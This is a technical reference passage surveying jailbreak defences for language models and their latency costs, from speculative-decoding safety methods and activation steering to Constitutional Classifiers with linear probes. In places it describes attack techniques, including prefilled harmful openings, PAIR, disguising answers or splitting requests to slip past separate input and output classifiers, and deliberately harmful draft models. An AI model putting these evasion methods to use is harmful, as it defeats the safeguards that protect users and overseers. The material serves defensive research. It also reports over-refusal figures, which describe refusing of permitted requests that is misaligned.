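A small model can repay its cost if it also drafts tokens for the large one. Speculative sampling, the method behind speculative decoding, works in rounds:

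1. The small model writes a few draft tokens, one after another.
2. The large model reads all of them in a single forward pass, which gives its own probabilities at every position. This takes about as long as producing one token, because the pass reads the weights only once.
3. The system goes through the draft from left to right. It accepts each token with probability min(1, p/q), where p is the large model's probability for the token and q the small model's.
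4. At the first rejection, it discards the rest of the draft and draws a replacement, with probabilities proportional to max(0, p − q).
5. If it accepts the whole draft, it takes one more token from the large model's final set of probabilities.

The acceptance and replacement rules together make every possible output exactly as likely as if the large model had written it alone.

Suppose the small model drafts three tokens at 2 ms each, the large model takes 20 ms to check them, and each draft token has an 80 percent chance of acceptance if the ones before it passed. The expected number of tokens per round is

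1 + 0.8 + 0.8² + 0.8³ = 2.95

A round takes 26 ms, so each token takes 8.8 ms instead of 20. The gain depends heavily on the acceptance rate.

| Acceptance rate | Tokens per round | Time for 200 tokens | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 2.95 | 1.8 s | 2.3× |
| 50% | 1.88 | 2.8 s | 1.4× |
| 20% | 1.25 | 4.2 s | 0.96× |
| 0% | 1 | 5.2 s | 0.77× |

Below an acceptance rate of about 23 percent, drafting takes longer than it saves.

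### An ordinary draft model doesn't change safety

Speculative decoding could be a risk if an unsafe draft model influenced the answer. Kadadekar (2026), in *Speculative Decoding at Temperature Zero*, tested this with greedy decoding. There, strict checking accepts a draft token only if it is the large model's first choice, so in theory the draft model can't affect the text.

The main test used three pairs of small Llama and Qwen models. The larger models in each pair refused 79, 97 and 98 percent of AdvBench requests, both with and without speculative decoding. About 9 percent of the answers differed in some detail between the two settings, which Kadadekar attributes to rounding, but the safety classification changed for only 10 of the 2,859 answers compared.

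Kadadekar then trained a draft model to prefer harmful answers. On its own, this model refused 2 percent of AdvBench requests, down from 93 percent before the training. When it was used as the draft model, all 4,006 answers were identical to those produced with the normal draft model. Changing the number format used in the calculations altered the wording of around half of the answers, but no safety score moved by more than 2.7 percentage points.

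These results apply only to greedy decoding, one serving program and single requests. For each pair, the main test could reliably detect only changes of at least about 7 to 8 points. Kadadekar also tried a looser acceptance rule. It made no detectable difference at temperature zero, but it could at higher temperatures, where the output no longer has to match the large model's choices.

For the same reason, a safe draft model can't make answers safer. To improve safety, a defence has to change the probabilities that the system checks the draft against.

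### Using disagreement as a warning

*Speculative Safety-Aware Decoding* (SSD; Wang, Zhu and Cheng, 2025) assumes that an operator has a small model with a safety property the large one lacks. Wang, Zhu and Cheng trained the 1.1-billion-parameter TinyLlama to return to a refusal even after a harmful opening. TinyLlama drafts three tokens at a time, and the system checks them against a mixture of the two models' probabilities, where α is the small model's weight.

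This didn't work with one fixed α. A high value made the answers less useful, because the small model is much less capable, and a low value gave too little protection. SSD therefore changes the mixture according to the match ratio, the share of recent tokens that the small model drafted and the system accepted. The two models tend to agree on harmless questions, but the ratio falls on a jailbreak because the large model may comply while the small one tries to refuse.

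SSD calculates the ratio after every seven tokens and compares it with a threshold, initially 0.6. Five matches out of seven pass, and four don't. The result determines which tokens the system considers next:

- **Intersection, when the ratio is high.** The system considers only tokens that rank highly in both models. If this would exclude the large model's top choices, it uses the large model's list instead. For Llama 2, α is 0.3.
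- **Union, when the ratio is low.** The system considers the top ten tokens from each model, so a refusal can win even if the large model ranks it very low. Here α is 0.8.

Suppose the large model assigns "Sure" a probability of 90 percent and "I" 2 percent, while the small model assigns them 3 and 90 percent. When α is 0.3, "Sure" leads by 64 to 28 percent, but when α is 0.8, "I" leads by 72 to 20. SSD always begins with the intersection and may write seven harmful tokens before it can switch, so the small model needs to be able to recover from a bad start.

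The table shows attack success rates when Wang and colleagues forced the first 20 tokens of the answer to be harmful. "Retrained" means they gave the large model the same safety training as the small one.

| Model | No defence | SafeDecoding | Retrained | SSD | Time per token with SSD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 34.2% | 34.6% | 4.5% | 5.8% | 0.89× |
| Llama 2 13B | 32.4% | 30.6% | not tested | 5.5% | 0.71× |
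| Vicuna 7B | 68.8% | 68.8% | 26.7% | 10.3% | 0.92× |

SafeDecoding hardly helps here because it guides only the first two tokens after the forced opening. It did better than SSD against other jailbreaks on Vicuna, where PAIR succeeded 4 percent of the time with SafeDecoding and 18 percent with SSD.

SSD barely changed over-refusal, which rose from 20.0 to 20.8 percent on XSTest for Llama 2 7B. Its main drawback was lower scores in mathematics. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, Llama 2 13B's score fell from 32.3 to 26.5 percent. The score of Llama 3.1 8B, a newer model, fell from 81.8 to 75.2 percent with SSD, while retraining the model instead reduced it to 10.3 percent.

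With SSD, Llama 2 13B takes 0.71 times as long to answer as it does undefended, so a 4-second answer would take 2.8 seconds. But the undefended model in this comparison didn't use speculative decoding. If an operator already had the 1.64× speedup from the mathematics tests described earlier, switching to SSD would make answers take about 16% longer.

Wang and colleagues averaged their timings over 50 prompts that mixed attacks with ordinary requests, so they report no separate speed for cases where the models disagree. When the match ratio is low, the system rejects more drafts, so generation must slow down at first. It may then speed up again, because the union mixture gives the small model 80 percent of the weight and should accept more of its drafts. The two models also agree more as the answer gets longer.

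### A signal from two small models

A small model can disagree with a large one simply because it knows less. SecDecoding, by Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *SecDecoding*, avoids this problem by comparing two small models that differ only in safety training. One is an ordinary model with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and the other is a copy fine-tuned on 36 harmful requests with refusals and 18 harmless questions. The system adds the difference between their logits to the large model's:

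logit = logit_large + α × (logit_safe − logit_ordinary)

Proxy tuning, an earlier method, uses the same subtraction, and Chawla and colleagues place its slowdown in the same range as AlignBeam's, 4.6 to 6.6×. What SecDecoding adds is a strength α that changes at every token:

α = 10 × (1 − exp(−10d)) × exp(−0.05(t − 1))

Here t is the token's position, and d measures how much the two small models differ on tokens typical of refusals. At the first token, α is 1.8 if d is 0.02 and 9.5 if d is 0.3. By token 41, a d of 0.3 gives an α of only 1.3. The system stops using the small models once α falls below one millionth. With d at 0.3, that would take more than 300 tokens, so guidance can last for a whole answer. It ends sooner if the small models come to agree.

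Average attack success across seven jailbreaks fell from 88 to 8 percent on a version of Qwen2 72B without safety training, and from 90 to 12 percent on a similar version of Llama 3 70B. With SafeDecoding, it was 79 and 71 percent, respectively. These rates come from a search for refusal phrases, so they may overstate the protection. On Qwen2 7B, scores for general instructions and knowledge hardly changed. On Llama 3 8B, the TruthfulQA score fell from 51.9 to 43.2 percent.

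Wang and colleagues measured speed with and without speculative decoding, using the safer small model to write the drafts.

| Tokens per second | No defence | SecDecoding | SecDecoding with drafts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 72B | 3.7 | 2.5 | 5.6 |
| Llama 3 70B | 7.2 | 2.3 | 7.2 |

Without drafting, the slowdown was 1.5× on Qwen and 3.1× on Llama, although the two small models add only 3 to 4 percent to the weights. The gap between added computation and added time is much wider than He and colleagues found, which suggests that the software ran the extra models inefficiently. Drafting more than made up for the delay on Qwen and just offset it on Llama. As with SSD, the undefended models ran without speculative decoding, which could have made them faster too.

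SecDecoding's main method adds the safety signal to the large model's logits, but the published algorithm for its drafting version adds the signal to the probabilities. The two versions could therefore choose different tokens, although Wang and colleagues describe drafting as lossless in theory, meaning that it leaves SecDecoding's answers unchanged. The safety results for one version may not hold exactly for the other.

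The SecDecoding paper also proposes using the method with models rented through an API that returns the probabilities of the top few tokens. The evidence for this is doubtful. Its GPT-3.5 Turbo figures are identical to those for Qwen2 7B with no defence, with SecDecoding and with two of the three other defences, which looks like a copying error.

### Attacks can remove the speedup

The speedup depends on agreement between the draft model and the large model, so an attacker can target that agreement. *Mistletoe* (2026) demonstrates an attack that makes the two models disagree, so that the system rejects most drafts while the answer stays largely the same. In the example above, a drop in the acceptance rate from 80 percent to zero would lengthen a 200-token answer from 1.8 to 5.2 seconds. Such an attack might also cause false alarms in a defence such as SSD, which treats disagreement as a sign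 of danger, although *Mistletoe* focuses on speed.

SafeSpec checks safety separately from whether the draft model and the large model agree. The large model checks whole reasoning steps instead of single tokens, and a small classifier uses its activations from the same forward pass to score each step for safety. On Qwen3 32B, a 2025 model, with a 1.7-billion-parameter draft model, Xu and colleagues report a 2.06× speedup on harmless requests and a 15 percent reduction in attack success. When the classifier detects a harmful step, the system rewinds and samples several replacements, so the speedup doesn't apply to attacks. An operator who planned capacity around harmless requests could run short when many jailbreaks arrived at once.

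## What do single-pass defences and output classifiers cost?

SafeSpec's classifier reads activations that the large model has already computed, so the check takes almost no extra time. Other defences also avoid generating text twice, by editing the activations, adding a few words to the prompt, or monitoring the answer and blocking it if it turns harmful. With the fastest of these, a 4-second answer still takes about 4 seconds, so anyone who proposes repeated correction has to justify a longer wait. But some methods that seem equally fast run an optimisation or a second model at every token, which slows them down.

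### Finding a safety direction

Instead of subtracting average activations to find a direction for steering, Shen, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Jailbreak Antidote*, use a statistical method and change only a small share of the numbers:

1. The model reads a set of harmless prompts and a set of plainly harmful ones. At several layers, the system records the activations at the last token, when the model has read the whole prompt.
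2. For each layer, principal component analysis finds the direction d along which the recorded activations vary most.
3. A mask m keeps the 5 percent of d's components with the largest absolute values and sets the rest to zero.
4. When a new request arrives, the system adds the masked direction to the activation h at the last token.

The edit is

h_new = h + α (d ⊙ m)

where ⊙ multiplies the two lists entry by entry and α sets the strength. If d were (0.9, 0.1, −0.4, 0.05) and the mask kept half of it, an α of 2 would add (1.8, 0, −0.8, 0).

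Principal component analysis finds the largest difference between the prompts, whatever it is, without using labels for which ones are harmful. The method therefore works only if harmfulness is the main difference. The analysis also yields a line with no indication of which end leads to refusals, so the designer has to pick that end.

In the deeper layers, harmful and harmless prompts form separate clusters, and jailbreaks lie between them. The edit pushes a jailbreak towards the harmful cluster, whose prompts the model normally refuses. With a negative α, the edit makes the model less safe than it is with no defence.

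Shen and colleagues tested ten jailbreaks on nine models from 2024 or earlier. The table gives attack success rates for four of the models. The figure in brackets is the share of ordinary requests on which a judge preferred the defended model's answer to the undefended model's, so 50 percent means no change.

| Model | No defence | Refusal examples in the prompt | Safety reminder | Jailbreak Antidote |
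|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 31.1% | 28.3% (38.9%) | 21.1% (39.4%) | 0.6% (53.0%) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 36.9% | 43.8% (36.4%) | 31.4% (41.2%) | 22.0% (51.9%) |
| Gemma 2 9B | 45.5% | 43.3% (38.6%) | 36.9% (42.5%) | 21.9% (47.4%) |
| Llama 3 70B | 38.6% | 38.2% (36.3%) | 28.2% (42.7%) | 0% (53.5%) |

Protection varies a great deal, even between Llama 3 8B and its direct successor, Llama 3.1 8B. On the newer model, SemanticSmooth, which rewords the prompt several times and compares the answers, let fewer attacks through (13.4 percent), but on ordinary requests judges preferred its answers only 26.6 percent of the time. The ordinary requests rarely touch on dangerous subjects, so Jailbreak Antidote's good scores are weak evidence about over-refusal.

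Shen and colleagues conclude that editing 5 percent of the numbers works as well as editing all of them, but in a separate test, editing all of them made answers to ordinary requests much worse. These results are compatible if the full edit moves the activation further at the same α. Editing only 0.5 percent did too little to help, and choosing the numbers at random usually worked less well than choosing the largest.

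Editing activations should add negligible delay. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers with 4,096 activations each, so editing all of them would take about 131,000 additions, while one forward pass takes about 16 billion operations. Jailbreak Antidote had the shortest time per query of the seven defences compared, but refusals are short, so it may be faster partly because it refuses more often.

InferAligner, another 2024 method, takes the steering direction from a safety-trained model and applies it to a related model without that training. It first checks whether the activations look like those of a harmful request, and adds nothing (equivalent to α = 0) if they don't. This check makes steering less likely to spoil answers to harmless requests, but a jailbreak whose activations look harmless isn't steered either.

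### Recalculating the edit at every token

A fixed direction can't adapt as the answer develops. RE-Control, also from 2024, trains a small network to predict the finished answer's reward model score from the current activations. At each token, it then searches for the change to the activations that would most increase the predicted score.

Dang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *DNAlign*, add a step meant to protect the model's ordinary knowledge. They collect the activations of 20,000 harmless prompts and find the main directions U along which these vary. The matrix

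P = I − UUᵀ

removes those directions from any edit. If harmless prompts varied only along the first of two axes, P would turn an edit of (3, 4) into (0, 4). At every token, DNAlign improves its edit u in 100 small steps:

u_new = u + η ∇V(h + Pu)

Here V is the predicted reward, ∇V its gradient and η the step size. The model generates each token only once, but the system does 100 rounds of calculation first.

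Dang and colleagues timed 1,000 prompts on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model.

| Batch size | No defence | RE-Control | DNAlign |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51.1 min | 71.5 min (1.40×) | 123.7 min (2.42×) |
| 10 | 10.6 min | 10.6 min (1.01×) | 12.4 min (1.18×) |

For a single user on an idle server, DNAlign is therefore about as slow as one round of critique and rewriting. Dang and colleagues attribute the delay to the projection P, but they also say it takes less than 0.1 percent of the total time, so the 100 steps are a more likely cause.

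The improvement with larger batches is harder to explain. If ten answers shared every optimisation step without making any step slower, the added time would fall tenfold, from 73 minutes to about 7. It actually fell to 1.9 minutes, and RE-Control's added time fell from 20 minutes to a few seconds. Something else must have changed between the two settings, so the 1.18× figure needs to be confirmed on another system.

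On a mixture of harmful and harmless prompts, the Qwen model's average reward rose from 0.55 to 0.94 with DNAlign and to 0.72 with RE-Control. A general quality rating out of 10 rose from 7.15 to 7.38 with DNAlign. The reward mixes helpfulness with harmlessness and comes from the same model that supplied the training signal for V. Dang and colleagues also report a 229 percent increase in reward on a set of toxic prompts, but this percentage means little because the scale has no natural zero, and they give no attack success rates for comparison.

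P removes part of the edit, but the system still adds the rest to the activations of harmless prompts. This can change the next token, so the claim that P leaves harmless answers untouched is too strong. In tests on six sets of harmless prompts, variety and coherence stayed close to those of the undefended model, while overall quality was slightly lower on some.

### A gate made from one artificial neuron

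The "single neuron" in the method of Shen, Lv and colleagues isn't one of the language model's own neurons, and the method edits no activations. It is a gate that decides when to mix in the probabilities of a small safety model. Before answering, the main model rates the request from 0 to 10 on severity, actionability, evasion and targeting. The overall risk is

r = max(S, S/2 + (P₁ + P₂)/4)

where S is the severity and P₁ and P₂ are the two highest of the other ratings. A request with a severity of 4 and other ratings of 8, 6 and 2 gets 5.5. Anything above 5 counts as risky and gives the safety model a weight of 0.9 instead of 0.1.

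During the answer, the gate keeps a running total v of the disagreement I between the two models, which lies between 0 and 1:

v_new = (1 − 1/τ) v + I

When v reaches a threshold, the system mixes the probabilities for that token and resets v. Suppose τ is 2 and the threshold is 1. Three disagreements of 0.6 in a row bring v to 0.6, 0.9 and 1.05, so the system mixes the probabilities for the third token. A disagreement of 0.6 followed by two of 0.1 brings v to 0.6, 0.4 and 0.3, so the system doesn't mix the probabilities for any of the three tokens.

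The gate protected well against attacks that force the start of the answer, including on models where SafeDecoding does little. When the answer began with 20 harmful tokens, the gate reduced attack success from 67.3 to 3.9 percent on Vicuna 7B and from 49.4 to 3.6 percent on Llama 3.1 8B. Qwen3 8B already resisted these attacks, but the gate reduced the success of PAIR against it from 26 to 8 percent.

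Llama's score on GSM8K, a maths benchmark, fell from 81.5 to 78.8 percent, a smaller drop than under SSD, which lowered it to 69.1 percent. Qwen3's score did not fall. The harm to borderline requests was larger. On FalseReject, a set of harmless questions that look dangerous, the share that Qwen3 answered usefully dropped from 60.0 to 45.1 percent. Shen, Lv and colleagues correctly describe the differences between defences on Qwen3 as marginal, but most of the defences made the model noticeably less useful.

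The small safety model has to run at every token because the gate needs it to measure disagreement. The method generated 17.8 tokens per second, and SSD generated 17.0. Without a speed for the undefended model, the slowdown from adding the defence is unknown.

### Reminders and refusal examples

An operator who can't access the model's activations or probabilities can still add text to the prompt. A safety reminder such as Self-Reminder tells the model to answer responsibly. In-context defence puts examples of refused requests before the user's question. Both methods lengthen only the prompt, which the model processes in parallel.

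Single-pass defences protect less than steering did in the same test, and they can make attacks more successful. Refusal examples raised attack success on Llama 3.1 8B from 36.9 to 43.8 percent. These defences take almost no time, but they made answers to ordinary requests worse on every model in the table above.

In the tests of the single-neuron method, Self-Reminder did less damage to a newer model than to an older one. It cut Llama 3.1 8B's GSM8K score from 81.5 to 69.1 percent and more than doubled its XSTest error rate, from 15.6 to 32.4 percent. On Qwen3 8B, which is a year newer, the GSM8K score fell by less than half a point, the XSTest error rate improved slightly, and PAIR's success rate fell from 26 to 14 percent. However, the reminder reduced Qwen3's rate of useful answers to FalseReject questions from 60.0 to 45.8 percent.

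### Writing a report on the request first

Safety Context Injection replaces the fixed reminder with a report on the particular request. In the one-pass version, a guard model writes a report of about 28 tokens. Xu and colleagues also built an agentic version, in which an analyst model chooses among tools that extract names and relations, match known jailbreak patterns, or classify the text for harm. After each result, the analyst decides whether to continue, up to a fixed number of steps. It then writes a longer report and recommends allowing, flagging or blocking the request.

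The table covers four jailbreaks on Qwen3-Thinking, a reasoning model, which writes out its thoughts before answering. The figures in brackets are average harm ratings on a scale from 1 (harmless) to 5. The agent ran on either DeepSeek-V3.2 or gpt-oss-20b.

| Attack | No defence | One-pass guard | Agent, DeepSeek | Agent, gpt-oss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DRA | 98% (3.18) | 67% (2.33) | 1% (1.00) | 15% (1.07) |
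| Chain-of-Lure, one turn | 75% (2.04) | 46% (1.23) | 7% (1.04) | 26% (1.05) |
| Chain-of-Lure, several turns | 100% (2.26) | 69% (1.34) | 54% (1.39) | 50% (1.04) |
| AutoRAN | 88% (2.77) | 70% (1.30) | 54% (1.05) | 27% (1.04) |

The percentages come from a search for refusal phrases and exaggerate the harm that remains with a defence in place. Half of the multi-turn attacks on the gpt-oss agent still counted as successes, but the average answer was almost harmless. A fifth attack, DarkCite, shows the same problem with no defence: its success rate was 82 percent, but its average harm rating was 1.00, the lowest possible. The guard therefore prevented hardly any harm by cutting that success rate to 20 percent.

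The longer reports average about 303 tokens with DeepSeek and 186 with gpt-oss. At 20 ms per token, a 28-token report delays the answer by about 0.6 seconds and a 303-token report by about 6 seconds, which is longer than the 4 seconds the answer itself takes. The agent's tool calls and reasoning add further delay, but Xu and colleagues count only the tokens in the reports and give no times. The agentic version generates the answer only once, but it may delay the first word as much as a critique and rewrite would.

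In one of Xu and colleagues' cases, the extra work caught a harmful request that the one-pass guard had labelled safe. The request asked for identity-theft methods under the pretext of teaching. With the one-pass guard, the protected model praised the plan and offered suggestions. When the DeepSeek agent flagged the request, the model discussed prevention and detection instead of methods. The gpt-oss agent blocked it, so the user got only a refusal. They didn't test harmless requests, so it is unclear how often the agents would flag or block real teachers.

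### A safety prefix for reasoning models

Reasoning models often write thousands of tokens before they answer, so a defence can affect the delay far more by changing the length of the reasoning than by adding a few tokens of its own. *SAFEPATH* (Jeung, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) starts the reasoning with the eight-token phrase "Let's think about safety first". In one version, the system inserts the phrase into every request without changing the weights. In the other, a short fine-tuning run teaches the model to write the phrase itself when a request is harmful.

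Jeung and colleagues used small models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 that had weak safety training. On the 8-billion-parameter model, inserting the phrase cut the harm score on StrongReject, a set of plainly harmful requests, from 37.3 to 9.8 percent. The fine-tuned version cut the score to zero and reduced the success rate of the PAIR jailbreak from 95.0 to 26.3 percent. Fine-tuning used 80 examples and took a minute and a half. The inserted phrase has no published results against jailbreaks.

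The wording matters because the phrase doesn't commit the model to refusing. Jeung and colleagues also trained a version that begins with "I think it's a harmful request". It scored 47.6 percent on MATH500, a set of mathematics problems, compared with 84.0 percent for SAFEPATH and 90.4 percent for the original model. The position also matters, as moving a similar phrase to the end of the reasoning raised the 8-billion-parameter model's harm score by 18 points.

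The fine-tuned model sometimes repeats the phrase in the middle of its reasoning, though its training covered only the beginning. It did so 0.22 times per answer on MATH500, 1.71 times on StrongReject and more than eight times under PAIR. This resembles self-correction with very little overhead, since the model changes course without deleting anything.

Jeung and colleagues timed each method on two sets of mathematics problems and one set of science questions. The table gives each method's average time relative to the original model's.

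| Method | Weights changed? | 7B model | 8B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFEPATH, fine-tuned | Yes | 0.88× | 1.06× |
| SAFEPATH, inserted phrase | No | 0.92× | 0.85× |
| ZeroThink: skip the reasoning | No | 0.30× | 0.98× |
| LessThink: insert one line of reasoning | No | 0.31× | 0.31× |
| Direct Refusal: train to refuse at once | Yes | 0.22× | 0.76× |
| SafeChain: train on safe reasoning | Yes | 1.20× | 1.09× |
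| Task Arithmetic: subtract harmful training | Yes | not tested | 4.6× |

The retrained models do no extra work per token, so their times differ from the original's because their answers are longer or shorter. Task Arithmetic fine-tunes a copy of the model on harmful answers and subtracts the resulting change from the original weights. The edited model took 14,241 seconds on average, 4.6 times the original's 3,087. The paper's text reports a nearly tenfold slowdown, but that applies only to MATH500, where the times were 35,673 and 3,694 seconds. On the other two sets, the edited model took less than 1.3 times as long. A plausible explanation is that it sometimes fails to stop, and a few endless answers account for most of the total time.

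The fast methods save time mostly by making the model reason less. Direct Refusal made the 7-billion-parameter model more than four times as fast, but lowered its score on AIME 2024, a set of competition problems, from 46.7 to 26.7 percent. ZeroThink also saves time, but the AIME score of the 32-billion-parameter model, the largest tested, fell from 63.3 to 30.0 percent. The same model scored 60.0 percent with the inserted SAFEPATH phrase. However, ZeroThink was safer than SAFEPATH, with an average harm score of 3.0 percent compared with 11.8 percent.

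Retraining can therefore add delay at run time. An operator comparing it with a defence around a frozen model has to time complete answers, because the time per token would show no difference.

### The first Constitutional Classifiers

A classifier can decide whether to show the user an answer without changing it. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) introduced a system that uses one classifier to check the request and another to check the answer as it streams. Developers write a "constitution", a plain-language list of what the model may and may not help with, and use a language model to generate the classifiers' training examples from it. The rules allow help with college chemistry homework, for example, but not with making chemical weapons.

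According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, this first system reduced the jailbreak success rate from 86 to 4.4 percent. It also increased computation by 23.7 percent and the refusal rate for harmless requests by 0.38 percentage points. Because the two classifiers worked separately, attackers could spread a dangerous request across harmless-looking material, or have the model disguise its answer so that it made sense only alongside the question.

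Such disguises also make the model less capable. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, tested two of them on Claude Opus 4 with a set of hard science questions. Its score fell from 74 percent to 49 percent with one disguise and 32 percent with the other. They did not find this very reassuring, because the loss varied so much between disguises that one with a smaller loss probably exists.

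The first remedy was an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the request while the model writes. It was harder to fool but needed 50 percent more computation than the original pair of classifiers. The rest of the work was meant to reduce that computation.

### Escalating from a cheap check to an expensive one

If a cheap check costs c₁ per exchange, an expensive one costs c₂, and the cheap check escalates a share q of exchanges, the average cost is

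c₁ + q × c₂

The first check can produce many false alarms because an alarm triggers a second check rather than a refusal. Cunningham and colleagues first used a classifier a third the size of the larger one and escalated about 10 percent of traffic. Average compute was then 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 of what the larger classifier would use on all traffic, and the small classifier accounted for 77 percent of it. To save more, they had to reduce the compute used by the first check.

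They replaced it with a linear probe, which takes a weighted sum of activations that the protected model computes anyway:

probability of harm = σ(w · h + b)

Here h contains the activations from all layers, w and b are learned in training, and σ converts any number into a probability. On a model with 27 billion parameters, such a probe would need about 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion operations per token, some 20,000 times as many.

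The probe has to score each token without access to later ones, but its training labels describe whole conversations. If a harmful and a harmless conversation begin with the same harmless text, ordinary training would teach the probe to give that text a 50 percent chance of harm. Cunningham and colleagues therefore weight each position by how harmful the probe rates it, so that the probe can rate a harmless opening as harmless without penalty. They also average the score over 16 tokens so that a single alarming word doesn't trigger the probe. If one token scores 8 and the other fifteen score −2, the average is −1.4, or a 20 percent probability of harm. In use, they replace the 16-token window with a running average because it requires storing only one number.

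When the probe's score passes a threshold, a classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5 reads the exchange. The final score is

0.55 × probe + 0.45 × classifier

The system keeps the probe's output because the probe and the classifier make different mistakes. On recorded jailbreaks, combining them worked better than using either alone or using two separate classifiers together.

The table compares four systems. A high-risk jailbreak is one that got detailed answers to more than five of eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

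| System | Relative computation | High-risk jailbreaks found | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| First generation, rebuilt | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then large | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The last system needs about a fortieth of the exchange classifier's computation. Escalating only 5.5 percent of traffic would account for an 18-fold reduction, and a newer classifier model that needs about a third as much computation more than explains the rest. Anthropic puts the added computation at roughly 1 percent for traffic to Claude Opus 4. This agrees with the table, since 3.5 percent of the first generation's 23.7 percent is 0.8 percent. Opus is a large model, and the same classifier would add a larger percentage to a small model's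 computation.

These figures measure computation, not waiting time. The classifier's checks can overlap with generation, as in the SentGuard simulation, so the delay is probably small. An escalated exchange could still pause if the classifier falls behind generation, and Cunningham and colleagues report no timings for that case.

### How good are the 0.05 percent and the security record?

During December 2025, the final system ran in the background on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and marked 0.05 percent of requests for refusal. Anthropic calls this an 87 percent drop from the first generation's rate of 0.38 percent. But the rebuilt first generation refused only 0.073 percent, and the drop from that rate is about a third. The version with two classifiers and no probe refused slightly fewer requests than the final system.

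The rate is low partly because the system covers only a few kinds of weapons, which most people never ask about. Chemists and biologists ask about topics closer to those the system blocks, and the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did. The rate can't be compared with over-refusal on XSTest, where every harmless question sounds dangerous.

People spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking the final system, and none found a universal jailbreak, meaning one that worked on all eight questions. The three newer systems all had lower rates of high-risk jailbreaks than the first generation. Their rates are based on only one, two and five discoveries, which is too few to rank the three against each other. Experts outside the paid programme did find universal jailbreaks for the two-classifier version, using automated tools and a lot of effort.

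### What blocking cannot do

A blocked user gets no answer. That is the right outcome for a request to make a nerve agent, but blocking the question about household cleaners withholds a warning that could prevent an accident. A rewriting defence can remove dangerous detail from the draft and keep the warning. The flagged identity-theft request got an answer about prevention, while the blocked one got no answer.

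Blocking can also cause a delay that no benchmark measures. When a system refuses a harmless question, the user may rephrase it and try again, which takes longer than any rewrite in this reference except the slowest. A system can reduce this problem without correcting the text, as Fable 5 does by redirecting flagged requests to an older model.

The low flag rates suggest a way to use correction with less delay. If a system rewrote only the 0.05 percent of answers that the final classifier flags, and each of those took 2.5 times as long as normal, the mean slowdown would be 1.0008×. In the earlier example, where 5 percent of requests triggered a rewrite, it was 1.075×.

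Streaming remains an obstacle to rewriting, because the user may already have read the text that needs changing. Unlike a block, which ends the exchange, a rewrite also gives an attacker another answer to work with, so the system would have to check the new text as well. Cunningham and colleagues suggest using the classifier's signal directly when choosing tokens, which would steer the model away from harm before there was anything to block.

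## How are slowdowns measured, and can the figures be compared?

The slowdowns in the previous sections range from less than 1× to more than 100×. Researchers measured them on different machines, with different prompts and often by different definitions. Some timed each token and others timed the whole answer, so the same defence can look slow in one paper and fast in another.

### Five measures that can disagree

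Xu and colleagues timed SafeDecoding with the average token generation time ratio (ATGR):

ATGR = average time per token with the defence / average time per token without it

The average token generation time ratio (ATGR) compares time per token because defences change the length of answers. But length also affects how long a user waits. Suppose a defence runs a second model of the same size at every step, which raises the time per token from 20 to 40 ms. The ATGR is then 2 for an answer of any length. Generation time falls from 4 seconds to 0.8 if the defence turns a 200-token harmful answer into a 20-token refusal, but rises from 4 seconds to 8 if a harmless question still gets a 200-token answer.

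End-to-end time runs from sending the request to receiving the last token, so it includes prefill and any checks. Time to first token starts at the same point but ends when the answer begins to appear. Two other measures count work instead of time. In *Jailbreak Antidote*, Shen and colleagues count defence tokens, all the tokens a defence uses internally and the user never sees. Floating-point operations (FLOPs) are the individual additions and multiplications the chip performs.

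The table applies the measures to the running example, with half a second of prefill. It assumes that ATGR counts only the tokens the user sees, and that two models process the prompt one after the other.

| Defence | ATGR | Generation time | First token | Defence tokens | FLOPs for generation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 4 s | 0.5 s | 0 | 1× |
| Second model, 20-token refusal | 2 | 0.8 s | 1 s | 0 | 0.2× |
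| Second model, 200-token answer | 2 | 8 s | 1 s | 0 | 2× |
| Critique and rewrite | 2.5 | 10 s | 6.5 s | 300 | 2.5× |
| Best-of-4 in parallel | about 1 | about 4 s | 4.5 s | 600 | 4× |
| 100-token safety reminder | about 1 | about 4 s | just over 0.5 s | 100 | about 1× |

Best-of-4 appears to cause no slowdown when measured by ATGR, but it uses more FLOPs than any other defence in the table. Users also wait nine times as long for the first word.

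End-to-end time also doesn't show how long the user waits for the first token. *DoubtProbe* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a defence that checks the request while the model writes the answer. The system holds the answer back until the check finishes, so the total time depends mainly on whichever takes longer, the check or the writing. If the check takes 3 seconds, the complete answer in the running example still arrives after 4.5 seconds, and the end-to-end slowdown is 1×. But the first token appears after 3 seconds instead of 0.5.

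### What a ratio per token leaves open

The definition of ATGR doesn't specify which tokens count. When a model critiques and rewrites its output, it generates every token at its normal speed, so the ATGR is 1 if hidden tokens count and 2.5 if only displayed tokens count.

A fixed delay raises the ratio more for short answers than for long ones. A one-second check before a 20-token refusal adds 50 ms per token, for an ATGR of 3.5. Before a 200-token answer, the same check adds 5 ms per token, for an ATGR of 1.25. The mean of these two ratios is about 2.4, but the ratio calculated from total time and total tokens is 1.45. If a paper reports only "average ATGR", the figure could be either one.

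### SafeDecoding's table

Xu and colleagues compared SafeDecoding with six other defences on two 7-billion-parameter models from 2023. Among the six, the perplexity filter rejects prompts that don't resemble natural language, and retokenization splits the words of the prompt into unusual tokens. Self-Examination has the model judge its own answer, and paraphrasing has a model reword the prompt first.

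| Defence | Vicuna | Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity filter | 0.88× | 0.88× |
| Self-Reminder | 1.01× | 1.01× |
| In-context defence | 1.01× | 1.01× |
| Retokenization | 1.04× | 1.03× |
| SafeDecoding | 1.07× | 1.03× |
| Self-Examination | 1.18× | 1.45× |
| Paraphrasing | 1.80× | 2.15× |

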